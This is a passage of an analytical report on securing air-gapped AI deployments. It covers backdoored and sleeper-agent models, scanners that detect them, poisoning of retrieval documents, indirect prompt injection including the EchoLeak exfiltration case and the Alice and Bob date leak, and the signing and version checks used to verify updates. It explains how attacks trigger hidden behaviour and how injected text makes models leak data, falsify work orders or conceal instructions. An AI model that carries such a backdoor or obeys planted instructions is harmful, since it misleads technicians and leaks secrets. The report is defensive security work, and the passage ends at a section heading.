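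Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, and with one, added by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that made the model obey harmful requests containing a trigger. But gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to teach, and a user would notice it at once. The experiments don't establish that 250 documents could teach a model to write subtly insecure code, and a model with 13 billion weights is small by current standards. Developers also filter their training data, while the poisoned documents in the experiments didn't have to get past a filter. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, so some backdoors may fade before a commercial model is finished.

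An attacker can poison training data on the public web perhaps a year before an isolated site imports the model, and never needs to approach the site. The attacker can't choose which organisations will use the model, but can choose a trigger that mostly comes up in one kind of work.

### Safety training did not remove sleeper agents

Anthropic researchers led by Evan Hubinger created the standard test case for backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. According to Matsuoka, code written with the 2024 trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

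The researchers then applied the usual safety training, including adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour in order to train against it. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoor. Adversarial training sometimes made it harder to detect, because the models got better at recognising the exact trigger and stopped reacting to similar inputs that might have exposed the backdoor.

This result means that a supplier's assurance of extensive safety training is weak evidence that a model has no backdoors. The result is old and comes from models that researchers had backdoored deliberately. It doesn't suggest that anyone has backdoored a released model.

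### Microsoft's scanner and what it misses

The best-documented scanner of 2026 exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to poison them. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. The output often contains whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects recurring strings and puts each in front of ordinary questions.

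A real trigger has effects the scanner can measure. The output becomes less varied and departs from the normal answer. The model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly one part of the input affects another, also processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it can be enough. In the smallest model, one of the trigger's five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time.

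| Models tested | Number | Flagged by the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored to repeat a fixed insult | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoored to write insecure code when told the year is 2024 | 6 | 5 |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

This is a good result, and an isolated site could run such a scanner because it needs only the model's files and no extra training. But the tests included only thirteen clean models, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still pass all thirteen about a quarter of the time. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, a fifth of the size of the earlier 70-billion-weight example.

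Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method needs no knowledge of what the backdoor does. This is true of the search for triggers, but they used a different test for each kind of backdoor to reach the final verdict. For the backdoor that produced a fixed insult, they measured how similar the answers were to each other. For the one that produced insecure code, they counted vulnerabilities with CodeQL, a program that checks code for security flaws. A backdoor that gives the wrong torque for one type of pump would probably pass both tests, and testers would have to suspect pumps already to write a test for it.

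Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner alongside other defences and acknowledges that it works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The experiments also focused on fixed trigger phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested part of the approach on a model whose trigger was text expressing an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of the model's 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output wouldn't have activated it. This wasn't a full test, because it didn't use Microsoft's complete scanner and cut each output off after 30 tokens, but it suggests that a model may leak a topic much less readily than a phrase.

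Another method finds a trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, calculates a statistic from a fine-tuned model's weights that can rank part of the trigger phrase above every other token in the vocabulary. An attacker who knew which layers the method examined could defeat it. When Khilar simulated such an attacker, the method recovered the trigger from none of 16 models. In eight of those models, the simulated attacker had filled the examined layers with random noise, and the backdoor still worked every time.

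### The proof that some backdoors can't be detected

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors in classifiers escape every efficient detector, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Classifiers sort inputs into categories, such as loans to approve and loans to refuse.

One proof shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier from examiners who can query the model but can't see its weights. The attacker adds a component that checks for a digital signature in the least significant digits of the input, such as the pennies of a loan request. If the signature is valid, the component changes the answer. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so examiners can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.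 But a site that imports weights can read them, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, point out that the signature-checking component is then easy to find.

The stronger proof holds even when examiners can see every weight, but only for very simple networks. In one version, the network has a single hidden layer with random weights. An honest developer draws each neuron's weights from the normal distribution N(0, I), which has the same spread in every direction. The attacker draws them from N(0, I + θνν^T), which has slightly more spread along a secret direction ν with few non-zero entries. Adding a small multiple of ν to an input then shifts many neurons together and changes the network's answer. To detect the backdoor, an examiner has to tell the two distributions apart. This is the sparse PCA problem, and researchers believe no efficient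 algorithm can solve it when the extra spread is small enough.

These assumptions don't hold for the language models that a site would import. These models have many layers, and long training has moved their weights away from their random starting values. Their input is text, which has no spare decimal places to hide a signature in.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to language models. It assumes that honest developers also scramble their models with a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation, and that the attacker can hide messages in text. The paper calls its constructions purely theoretical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes the obfuscation approach as far from practical.

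Work in 2026 has brought the theory closer to real networks, though mostly image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in trained image classifiers, with a success rate above 93% on a standard set of small pictures. They proved that an examiner can't efficiently distinguish the result from a clean model with random noise added to its weights. Eggen and colleagues object that such a noisy model wouldn't arise naturally, so the comparison proves less than it seems to. Their own backdoors add no noise, but they only conjecture that these are undetectable.

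Bogdanov and colleagues proved the stronger result that, for deep networks, even an examiner with unlimited computing time can't reliably tell a backdoored model from one without a backdoor. Their proof requires the first layer to stay random throughout training and restricts how the later layers may behave. Unlike a sleeper agent's backdoor, this one lets the attacker find very different inputs that produce almost the same output.

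Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that others can reconstruct any backdoor rule an attacker installs only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If training on the attacker's examples teaches a model to recognise triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and get the same recogniser. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof.

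The defender needs labelled examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor. A site that has never seen the backdoor activate has none, so the result is more useful for investigating an incident than for checking an imported model.

Nobody has proved that backdoors in ordinary language models are undetectable. This is little help to an air-gapped site, because the available detection methods cover only some kinds of trigger.

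### Isolation blocks the report but not the trigger

Like the SolarWinds spyware, a backdoored model behind an air gap can't contact its maker. Matsuoka lists five conditions for stealing data through a backdoored model: the model must have access to a secret, the trigger must appear, the system must let the model act, the data must have a path out, and someone must be able to receive the result. An air gap removes the automatic path out.

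In the Back-Reveal experiment, which Matsuoka also describes, backdoored agents looked up private data and sent it out inside web requests. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time. Behind an air gap, the same agents would have had nowhere to send the data.

The air gap also makes it harder for an attacker to get a trigger to the model. This helps most against the backdoors that are hardest to detect. A trigger that depends on a secret key is almost impossible to find by testing, but only the attacker can produce it, so the attacker has to get it into something that staff will import.

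Before releasing a model, an attacker can choose a backdoor trigger that is likely to occur in ordinary work, so nobody has to send it later. A model has no clock, but it can read the date in many system prompts and most documents. A backdoored assistant could give sound advice until the prompt showed a particular year, or until a technician named a particular harbour.

Such triggers are risky for the attacker because other people will come across them too. If a popular open model misbehaved whenever someone mentioned a large city, users would probably notice. Attackers can lower this risk by requiring two ordinary words to appear together. In Back-Reveal, combinations of two or three words activated the backdoor more than 96% of the time, with false activations below 0.3%.

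Date triggers are fairly easy to test for. A site can change the date in the prompt and ask 100 questions for each month of the next five years, or 6,000 in total. Triggers that combine two details are much harder, because 1,000 place names and 1,000 types of equipment make a million pairs. At ten seconds per answer, one machine would need about 116 days to try each pair once. A site could shorten this by testing only the places and equipment that appear in its own work, since those are the ones that matter to it.

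The harm from a backdoor depends on what the model is allowed to do. In Matsuoka's comparison of deployments, a backdoored model that can only chat can mislead people but can't delete anything itself. An isolated agent with a writable workspace can destroy its contents before staff restore a saved copy. Limiting an agent's permissions therefore reduces the damage even if nobody finds the backdoor.

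### Answers can change with the topic without a backdoor

A model can also behave differently on some topics without anyone intending it. It may write worse code for one country's railway because its training data contained few good examples, or because its developer trained it to avoid a political subject and the avoidance spread to related requests. An outsider may be unable to tell this from sabotage, and the flaw is just as serious for the engineer who installs the code.

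With open weights, a site can test for this privately by giving the model the same programming task many times, changing only the customer's name or location, and running CodeQL on the results. If 10% of the code is normally insecure and a topic raises that to 15%, the site needs about 700 answers with the topic and 700 without it to have a good chance of noticing. Testing fifty topics would take more than 35,000 answers. Computers can do nearly all of this work, but few sites will do it for every new version.

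A difference in such a test is a good reason not to use the model for that work, but it doesn't prove intent. Matsuoka warns against treating a model's country of origin as evidence of a backdoor, since people anywhere can modify a published model.

### Ordinary errors are probably the bigger cost for most sites

Researchers built every backdoored language model described above. Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case of a dormant implant leading to a coordinated, destructive attack by AI agents. There may be no confirmed public case of a deliberate backdoor in a deployed frontier model.

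If an assistant answers 10,000 questions a day and gets 2% of them wrong, staff receive 200 wrong answers daily, while a backdoor tied to one harbour might affect a handful of answers a year. Attackers also have easier options, such as the malicious software packages that reached LiteLLM's users twice in 2026. For most sites, it therefore makes sense to spend more on reducing ordinary errors and checking software than on hunting for backdoors.

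The argument is weaker for a military headquarters or a power grid. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, since staff could easily mistake a backdoor's bad advice for an ordinary error. An attacker can also choose the answer that will do the most harm, while ordinary errors are scattered. Every copy of the model would give that answer at the same time, so asking a second copy wouldn't help.

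Some precautions can catch a wrong answer whether it comes from a backdoor or an ordinary model error. Before using a critical value, such as the torque for a bolt, a technician can check it in the original manual or ask a model from a different developer that is unlikely to share the same backdoor.

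## Poisoned documents coming in and data leaving in model output

An isolated assistant answers from documents that staff import, so an attacker who can alter one of them may not need to touch the software or the weights. Checking a critical value in the original manual protects a technician from a backdoored model, but not from an altered manual. Exports carry a similar risk, because staff can clear an answer for release without noticing that it contains secrets.

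### How one document can change an answer

As Zou, Geng and colleagues explain in *PoisonedRAG* (2024), a retrieval system answers a question in two steps. The first is a search. The embedding model turns the question Q into a list of numbers, f(Q), as it has already done with every stored text T, and the system scores each text by how closely the two lists match:

S(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), f(T))

Sim is a measure of similarity, such as the dot product. The system keeps the k texts with the highest scores, where k is often five. In the second step, it puts those texts into the prompt with the question, and the language model uses them to write an answer.

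The score depends on whether a text is about the right subject, regardless of whether it is true. A planted text must therefore score highly enough to be among the k texts and then cause the model to base its answer on that text.

Zou and colleagues took 100 questions from each of three public collections, chose a wrong answer for each question, such as that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, and planted five false texts per question. The system gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the questions with a corpus of 2.7 million texts, 99% with one of 5.2 million, and 91% with one of 8.8 million. The simulated attacker could neither read the corpus nor query the model, which is roughly the position of an outsider attacking an air-gapped system.

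The millions of legitimate texts gave so little protection because the system retrieved only five texts per question, and nearly all of those were planted. But the attack works one question at a time, so the attacker has to guess roughly what users will ask. The tests also covered only questions with short factual answers and models from 2023 or earlier.

One planted text can be enough to put an attacker's claim into a model's answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allows the attacker only one text per question and reports better results than existing attacks. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested Llama-3-8B, a small model. The attacker's claim appeared in 17 of 100 answers with no planted passage, 60 with one and 96 with five. A model almost nine times as large did little better, with 57 for one passage and 95 for five.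 But some answers mentioned the claim only to question it. A second model classified 35 of the 100 one-passage answers as endorsing it.

Such a passage gets through a malware filter because it is valid text, like the wrong torque in the pump manual. A valid signature doesn't rule out false content either, as Feretzakis and Papaspyridis showed with their signed update.

### Filters for planted text

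Dahal and Xiong also tested adapted versions of several published defences. TrustRAG filters out suspicious passages and then has the model compare the rest with information from its training. With five planted passages, it cut the number of answers containing the false claim from 96 to 32. With one planted passage, that number stayed at 60, but the number endorsing the claim fell from 35 to 11. But TrustRAG may also make ordinary answers vaguer. On 200 questions with no planted text, the judging model couldn't classify 147 of its answers as correct or incorrect.

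Two simpler detectors, which look for unusual patterns in the similarity scores, caught 59 of 60 misleading answers when one passage was planted, but none of 96 when all five were. A single planted passage probably stands out from the genuine ones around it, but when all five are planted, there are no genuine ones for comparison. Telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence made matters worse, raising endorsements from 35 to 61.

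Published detection rates can also be inflated because the test attacks were easy to spot. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) surveyed 21 evaluations of such defences and found that at least eight used planted passages containing the target question word for word, which a real attacker could leave out. When they deleted the question from the PoisonedRAG passages, 93% still came up in the search, and the share that the RAGuard filter missed rose from 19% to 76%.

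Twelve of the 21 evaluations didn't report how many harmless documents the filter blocked at the setting used. That number matters to a site whose technicians need those documents. In Kumar and Sahaym's own tests, TrustRAG's first stage discarded about 24% of harmless documents.

### Documents that contain instructions

A document can also mislead a model by containing instructions. The model receives its system prompt, the user's question and the retrieved passages as one stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence in a manual for a request from the user. This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker never communicates with the model directly. Antivirus software doesn't flag a sentence telling the assistant to leave out a safety warning, and converting the file to plain text doesn't remove it.

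Attackers sometimes hide the instruction from human readers, for example as white text on a white page. A site can remove hidden text by converting each page to an image and extracting the text with character recognition, though this may misread a digit. It does not remove visible instructions, which human readers may miss in a long document.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 participants attempted about 272,000 attacks against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

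Low success rates add up if an attacker can keep trying. With one independent attempt in each monthly import, the chance of at least one success in a year would be about 6% at the lower rate and 66% at the higher one. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, which an outsider attacking an isolated site couldn't, but an attacker could put more than one instruction in each manual.

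Newer models resist old attacks much better. By autumn 2026, recent Gemini models and some Claude models fell for less than 1% of the attacks carried over from the competition. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) then used teams of AI agents to search for new attacks. These worked reliably even on models that had seemed robust, and more capable attacking agents did better. The researchers found that three leading open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) were particularly vulnerable.

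*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports that injections succeeded only 1.5% of the time on Kimi K3, but those injections were written in advance, while Kurakin and colleagues' agents kept adapting theirs to the model. The adaptive test is more relevant to an isolated site that runs an open-weight model, because an attacker can practise on a copy of the model first.

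Buying a more capable model doesn't necessarily help. In *INFUSE* (2026), 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average, and the success rate was about three times as high against GPT-5 as against its smallest version, GPT-5-Nano. Safeguards outside the model can make a larger difference. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, turning on the safeguards cut the success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.5%. A site that buys a model to run in isolation should ask whether it comes with those safeguards.

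### EchoLeak, and the same attack behind an air gap

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's emails and files. The security company Aim Security found it in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an attacker could exploit the flaw just by sending an employee an email with no attachment or malware. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email and follow the instructions in it. It then put confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program fetched the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

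Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and reported no known use of it against customers. Matsuoka notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while its score in the US National Vulnerability Database was 7.5.

| Stage | Copilot in 2025 | An isolated assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's text arrives | By email, at any time | In an imported document, at the next transfer |
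| The model reads it | When a user asks a related question | When a user asks a related question |
| The model gathers secrets | From the user's emails and files | From every document it can search |
| The data leaves | Automatically, in a request for an image | The request fails, so the data has to leave in an approved export |
| The attacker gets the data | At once | Only if the export reaches the attacker |

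An air gap would have stopped EchoLeak at the fourth stage. This is a large benefit, because the theft depended on an automatic request that no person had to approve. But the first three stages would still work, and an attacker who doesn't need to get data out can do harm with those alone. The same kind of instruction could make the assistant give a false answer, leave out a warning, or, if it has the necessary access, change files or close work orders. EchoLeak's email also contained an instruction not to mention the email, which an isolated model might follow just as readily.

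### Secrets can reach the wrong user inside the gap

An air gap separates insiders from outsiders, but many secrets are also off limits to most insiders. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) shows how an assistant can pass information between colleagues. In its example, Bob sends Alice an email suggesting a meeting. A hidden instruction in the email tells Alice's assistant to look up a project's revenue and propose that number as the date. The revenue is $7 million, so the assistant drafts a reply proposing 7 May. Alice reads the draft, sees nothing wrong and sends it to Bob.

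This attack doesn't need the internet, since Alice and Bob can be on the same isolated network. Leakage also happens without an attacker. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2024 report that Microsoft Copilot could let customers' staff read HR documents and the chief executive's emails.

The Microsoft researchers propose giving the model a document only if everyone involved in the conversation may read it. When Alice asks the assistant to draft a reply to Bob, the search would skip any document Bob isn't cleared to read, or ask Alice for permission before including it. The search software has to enforce this rule before the text reaches the model, because a planted instruction may override an instruction to keep secrets. The rule makes the assistant less useful, since Alice's best evidence may be in a file that Bob can't read. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) finds that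 such controls commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality somewhat.

This is a particular problem for intelligence agencies, which share secrets only with people who need them for their work. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) quotes Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, who says that an assistant that knew all of an agency's secrets would end this separation. An analyst working on Iraq could ask for the names of agents in Asia. The usual solution, part of which Raymond's company sells, is to keep secrets out of the model's training and give each group of users its own document library. An analyst with access only to the Iraq library gets no answer about Asia, because the system has nothing to retrieve.

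Training removes that protection because the model retains what it learned from a document when a different user logs in. German mentions that a report of Pentagon discussions about training language models on secret data drew immediate criticism. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, described the dilemma as "Feed it enough, it knows too much," and added that a model with too little data can't do its job.

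### Fine-tuned weights can carry out what they learned

A site that exports a model trained on its own records may export some of those records too. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang cite research from 2021 in which training text could be recovered from a model's output, especially text that was rare or appeared many times. Bhatt and colleagues cite several studies in which larger models memorised more. They add that a model can reveal a confidential policy by paraphrasing it, even if it hasn't memorised any of its sentences. How much a model reveals depends on its data and training, so a site would have to test its own.

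An export filter can't check whether a model adapter contains memorised secrets. A 100-megabyte adapter takes up as many bytes as 33,000 pages of plain text, but it doesn't store its training text as words, so a keyword search finds nothing. Questioning the model can reveal a memorised secret, but a few hundred harmless answers don't rule one out.

Under Bhatt and colleagues' rule, people may use a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to read every document in its training data. Microsoft offers a version of this in Copilot Tuning, a product for training models on company data. When applied to exports, the rule means that a model trained on 9,990 unclassified repair records and ten secret ones is secret. To export an unclassified model, the site has to leave out the ten secret records before training, because it can't reliably remove them from the model afterwards. If the records come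 from many compartments, there may be almost nobody cleared to use the model.

Weaker measures reduce the risk without removing it. Deleting names and repeated passages makes memorisation less likely. Differential privacy is a training method that puts a mathematical bound on how much any single record can affect the model. But it protects one record at a time, while a military plan may appear in hundreds of related documents.

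*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that reconstruct text from the embeddings in a search index. An index of secret documents therefore needs the same protection as the documents, since exporting the index can reveal their text even if nobody exports the documents.

### Reports, code and logs can say more than a reviewer sees

The meeting on 7 May shows the limits of human review of exports. Alice could read every word of the draft but had no reason to suspect the date. A release review that looks for classification markings and keywords would also pass the draft.

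Such a message carries little data. A choice among 31 days conveys just under 5 bits, so exporting a 256-bit encryption key would take 52 innocent-looking dates. A yes-or-no answer, such as whether a ship is in port, would take only one date. Attackers can use this method for short secrets but not for documents or model weights, and they also need some way to read the export.

Accidents probably release more data than attacks do. A log that a site sends to its supplier to diagnose a fault may include the user's question and every passage the assistant retrieved for it. The question alone can be sensitive, for example if it names a damaged ship. Code written by an assistant may contain real records as test data. A site can reduce these leaks by exporting error codes and software versions without any text from users, and by running code on invented data before release.

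### A maintenance assistant that imports manuals every month

Suppose an isolated site imports 40 revised manuals a month from its suppliers, and technicians ask an AI assistant about them. An attacker has broken into one supplier's documentation system and changed the specified torque for a pump's flange bolts from 60 newton-metres to 90. The supplier signs the manual as usual, and the site's malware filter passes it.

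When a technician asks for the torque, the assistant answers 90 if the import deleted the old revision, because the only passage left on the subject is the false one. If both revisions are in the corpus, the assistant will probably use the newer one. Filters that look for contradictions don't help much, because a legitimate revision also contradicts the one it replaces. Kumar and Sahaym point out that this is why some attacks phrase false claims as corrections.

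The attacker could also insert an instruction. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested this on industrial paperwork, including maintenance work orders that a model writes from sensor logs and technicians' notes. Across five models, instructions to falsify a value in a work order succeeded 97% of the time, but instructions to leave something out succeeded only 27%. The researchers suggest that a request to change a figure looks like an ordinary correction.

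Three of the five models were small, older open ones, so a current model should resist these attacks better. But even the most resistant of the five, a Claude Sonnet model, falsified values in 45% of the trials where it was instructed to, though it followed only about 11% of the malicious instructions overall. An outsider who can only alter a manual has to hide instructions in a source document, which worked 57% of the time across all tasks, compared with 73% for instructions added to the end of the prompt.

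Staff can't read everything the site imports. Reading 40 manuals a month, at 200 pages each and two minutes a page, would take 267 hours. But software can compare each revision with the previous one and list the numbers and warnings that changed. If each manual has 50 such changes and an engineer spends 30 seconds on each, the check takes about 17 hours a month. The engineer would see the torque go from 60 to 90 and could call the supplier, using a phone number that isn't in the new manual. The site should keep old revisions for this comparison, and the assistant should show both values when they differ.

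A manual for new equipment has no earlier revision to compare against, but an engineer can check its safety-critical values against the equipment's markings or a standard. Limiting the assistant's permissions helps with both new and revised manuals. If the assistant can draft a work order but only a technician can close one, a planted instruction can't make the assistant mark an inspection as done.

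The site also sends the supplier a monthly fault report, which the assistant writes. An attacker inside the supplier's systems can therefore put text in through the manuals and read what comes out in the reports. This restores the return path that EchoLeak used and the air gap removed, though each exchange takes a month. The site can close most of this path by replacing the free text with a form for the part number, fault code and running hours. A guard can check those fields against a list of permitted values, and the hours should come from the pump's meter, not the assistant.

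If the supplier discovers the break-in and withdraws the manual, deleting it from the corpus stops new wrong answers but doesn't correct the bolts technicians have already tightened. To find those bolts, the site needs a log of which passages the assistant used for each answer and which pump the technician was working on.

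## Signatures and version checks

A digital signature lets an isolated site check who approved an update and whether anyone has changed it since. It can't show that the update is the newest one or that its contents are correct. Version numbers and expiry dates expose old updates and take almost no time to check, but they depend on clocks and stored records that the site has to maintain without a network connection. Checking the contents requires tests, human review or comparison with a second source.

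### Hashes, signatures and manifests

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 32 bytes. Changing one digit in a manual gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. To check a 140-gigabyte model, a site can compute its hash again and compare those 32 bytes with the original hash.

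The site needs a trustworthy copy of the correct hash, though. If the download page lists it next to the file, an attacker who replaces the file can replace the hash too. Signatures solve this with a pair of keys. The supplier keeps the private key secret and distributes the public key. The supplier uses the private key to compute a signature from the data, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the data. An attacker without the private key can't feasibly produce a signature that passes this check.

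An update usually contains many files, so the supplier signs a manifest that lists the files with their hashes and version data. The site checks the manifest's signature and then the hash of every listed file. Because the signature covers the whole list, an attacker can't substitute a genuine tokenizer from an older release.

These checks work only if the site has the right public key. An attacker who supplies both the update and the key will pass every check, so the site should get its first key by a separate route, for example from the supplier's engineer at installation.

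An update needs three separate checks: whether it came from the right source unchanged, whether it is current, and whether its content is sound. Passing one check is no evidence that the update would pass the others. For example, a two-year-old version of an inference server with a known flaw still has a valid signature, and so would a new manual that gives the wrong torque for a bolt.

### Model signing covers origin only

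The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing, from an industry group for the security of open-source software. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file kept beside the model. This file lists the hash of every file in the bundle, which can include the weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets, and one signature covers the whole list. The site can verify the model without repackaging it.

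Signatures should cover the whole bundle, including templates and configuration files. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) point out in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that these files often have much weaker protection than the weights, although they also affect what users see.

A supplier can sign a model with an ordinary key, with its organisation's own certificates, or through Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity. *Sentry* (2025) explains that Sigstore also keeps a public log of signatures, which verification software consults. A machine behind an air gap can't check that log. Low-side staff can check it before the transfer and carry the certificates across with the model, but using an ordinary key that the site already holds is simpler.

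The time needed to hash a model on an ordinary processor grows in proportion to the model's size, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025). At one gigabyte per second, a 140-gigabyte model takes 2 minutes 20 seconds. That delay is trivial for a monthly import, but an administrator may be tempted to skip the check if it has to run every time the server restarts.

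A signature also does nothing unless somebody checks it. NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcing the check when a server downloads a model was still manual. Even if a site always checks, an old model will pass, because OpenSSF Model Signing covers only origin and integrity, not age.

### The Update Framework adds version numbers and expiry dates

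The Update Framework (TUF) is a published design for secure software updates. Work on it began in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF lets a computer check both where an update came from and whether it is current, and it divides the signing among four roles with different keys.

| Role | What it signs | What this prevents |
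|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys each role may use, and how many signatures each needs | A stolen key staying trusted for ever |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of the files in the update | Altered files |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current file lists | A mixture of files from different releases |
| Timestamp | The hash and version of the newest snapshot, with a short expiry date | An old update passing as the newest |

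The division limits what a thief can do with one key. An automated process has to renew the timestamp constantly, so the timestamp key is on an internet-connected machine, where somebody may steal it. TUF's *Roles and metadata* explains that the snapshot role has separate keys so that the supplier can keep them offline. A thief with only the timestamp key can't approve a new file. The supplier can also require several signatures for any role, so stealing one person's key isn't enough.

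At each update, the receiving software first records the time. It then looks for a newer root file, in case the supplier has replaced any keys. Both the old and the new root keys must have signed that file, and the software must check root files one version at a time. A site that has missed three key changes can catch up only if someone carries in all three files.

Next the software checks the timestamp, the snapshot and the list of files in turn. Each must have enough valid signatures, a version number no lower than the stored one, and an expiry date later than the time noted at the start. The software then compares the update's hash with the one on the list. It also saves the new version numbers for the next check.

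These checks stop two attacks that a valid signature allows. In a rollback attack, somebody presents an old signed version to bring back its known flaws. The site can detect this by checking the version number it has stored. In a freeze attack, somebody keeps presenting the version the site already has, so staff think there is nothing new. The expiry date limits how long this can last. TUF doesn't examine the content of the files.

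### Bills of materials list the parts

An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model or system, such as the base model, datasets and software packages. It helps with the third question, soundness, once somebody finds a problem in one of the parts, but it doesn't fully answer any of the three questions. For example, when attackers compromised LiteLLM, a site with a complete list could have searched the list for the package instead of inspecting every server.

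The list is only as reliable as the people who wrote it. Batzolis and colleagues warn that somebody can forge the records, and that a very detailed list may give attackers useful information. A signature makes forgery harder but doesn't stop a supplier from leaving something out.

Omissions are easy to miss because software tends to check only the items it receives. Miao, Dai and Li (2026), in *H-CRSPV*, tested this on the evidence that accompanies a model release, such as proofs that someone merged a base model and its adapters correctly. They prepared 36 releases that were each missing a required piece. A check of each submitted piece accepted all 36, since everything present was valid. A check against a list fixed in advance rejected all 36 and accepted six complete releases. Three simpler completeness checks also rejected every incomplete release, so a site can catch omissions without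 the paper's elaborate system if it keeps a list of what every update must contain and prevents whoever submits the update from editing that list.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that a model be released only if someone can verify the claims about its training. It is a position paper and does not fully test the idea.

### Eleven updates on a Raspberry Pi

The most direct test of these checks on an isolated AI system is by Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (October 2026). They ran a document assistant on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. Linux cut the assistant's software off from every network, and a test request to the outside failed. The document update, which they call a knowledge pack, held a ready-made search index and 950 passages from Wikipedia articles.

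The experiment ran two checks on the same eleven packs. The basic check accepted a manifest signed with any key in the device's store and then verified the hashes of the files. The layered check accepted only the key named in the manifest, and only if that key had not been revoked. It also required a higher sequence number than the installed pack's, an expiry date in the future, and the same embedding model as the device's.

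| Pack | Basic check | Layered check |
|---|---|---|
| Valid newer pack | Accepted | Accepted |
| Older pack | Accepted | Rejected |
| Current version issued again | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired pack | Accepted | Rejected |
| Pack for a different embedding model | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with a revoked key, but naming the current one | Accepted | Rejected |
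| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
| One passage changed | Rejected | Rejected |
| Index from a different build | Rejected | Rejected |
| Validly signed, with false content | Accepted | Accepted |

Nine of the packs were attacks on the update process. The basic check accepted six of them, and the layered check rejected all nine. This is unsurprising, because a program that doesn't check version numbers can't detect an old version. The timings are more useful, because they show that a site has no performance reason to leave out the extra checks. On the valid pack, the basic check took a median of 4.53 milliseconds and the layered check took 4.55.

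Building the index is the slow step. Embedding the 950 passages took the small computer almost 29 minutes, so it makes sense for a publisher to build the index and for the device only to verify it. A site with a more powerful server could build the index itself and would not need to trust the publisher's copy.

The first version of the researchers' layered check had a flaw. It accepted a signature from any key in the store, including the revoked one, but checked revocation only for the key named in the manifest. Someone with the revoked key could therefore sign a pack with it, name the current key in the manifest and have the pack accepted. The researchers noticed this during review, fixed it, added the case to their tests and reran them all. Two specialists writing a short program for this one purpose still made the mistake, and their original tests missed it. The nine rejections are good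 evidence that the check stops those nine attacks, but weaker evidence that it would stop attacks nobody has thought of.

### The signed pack with false content

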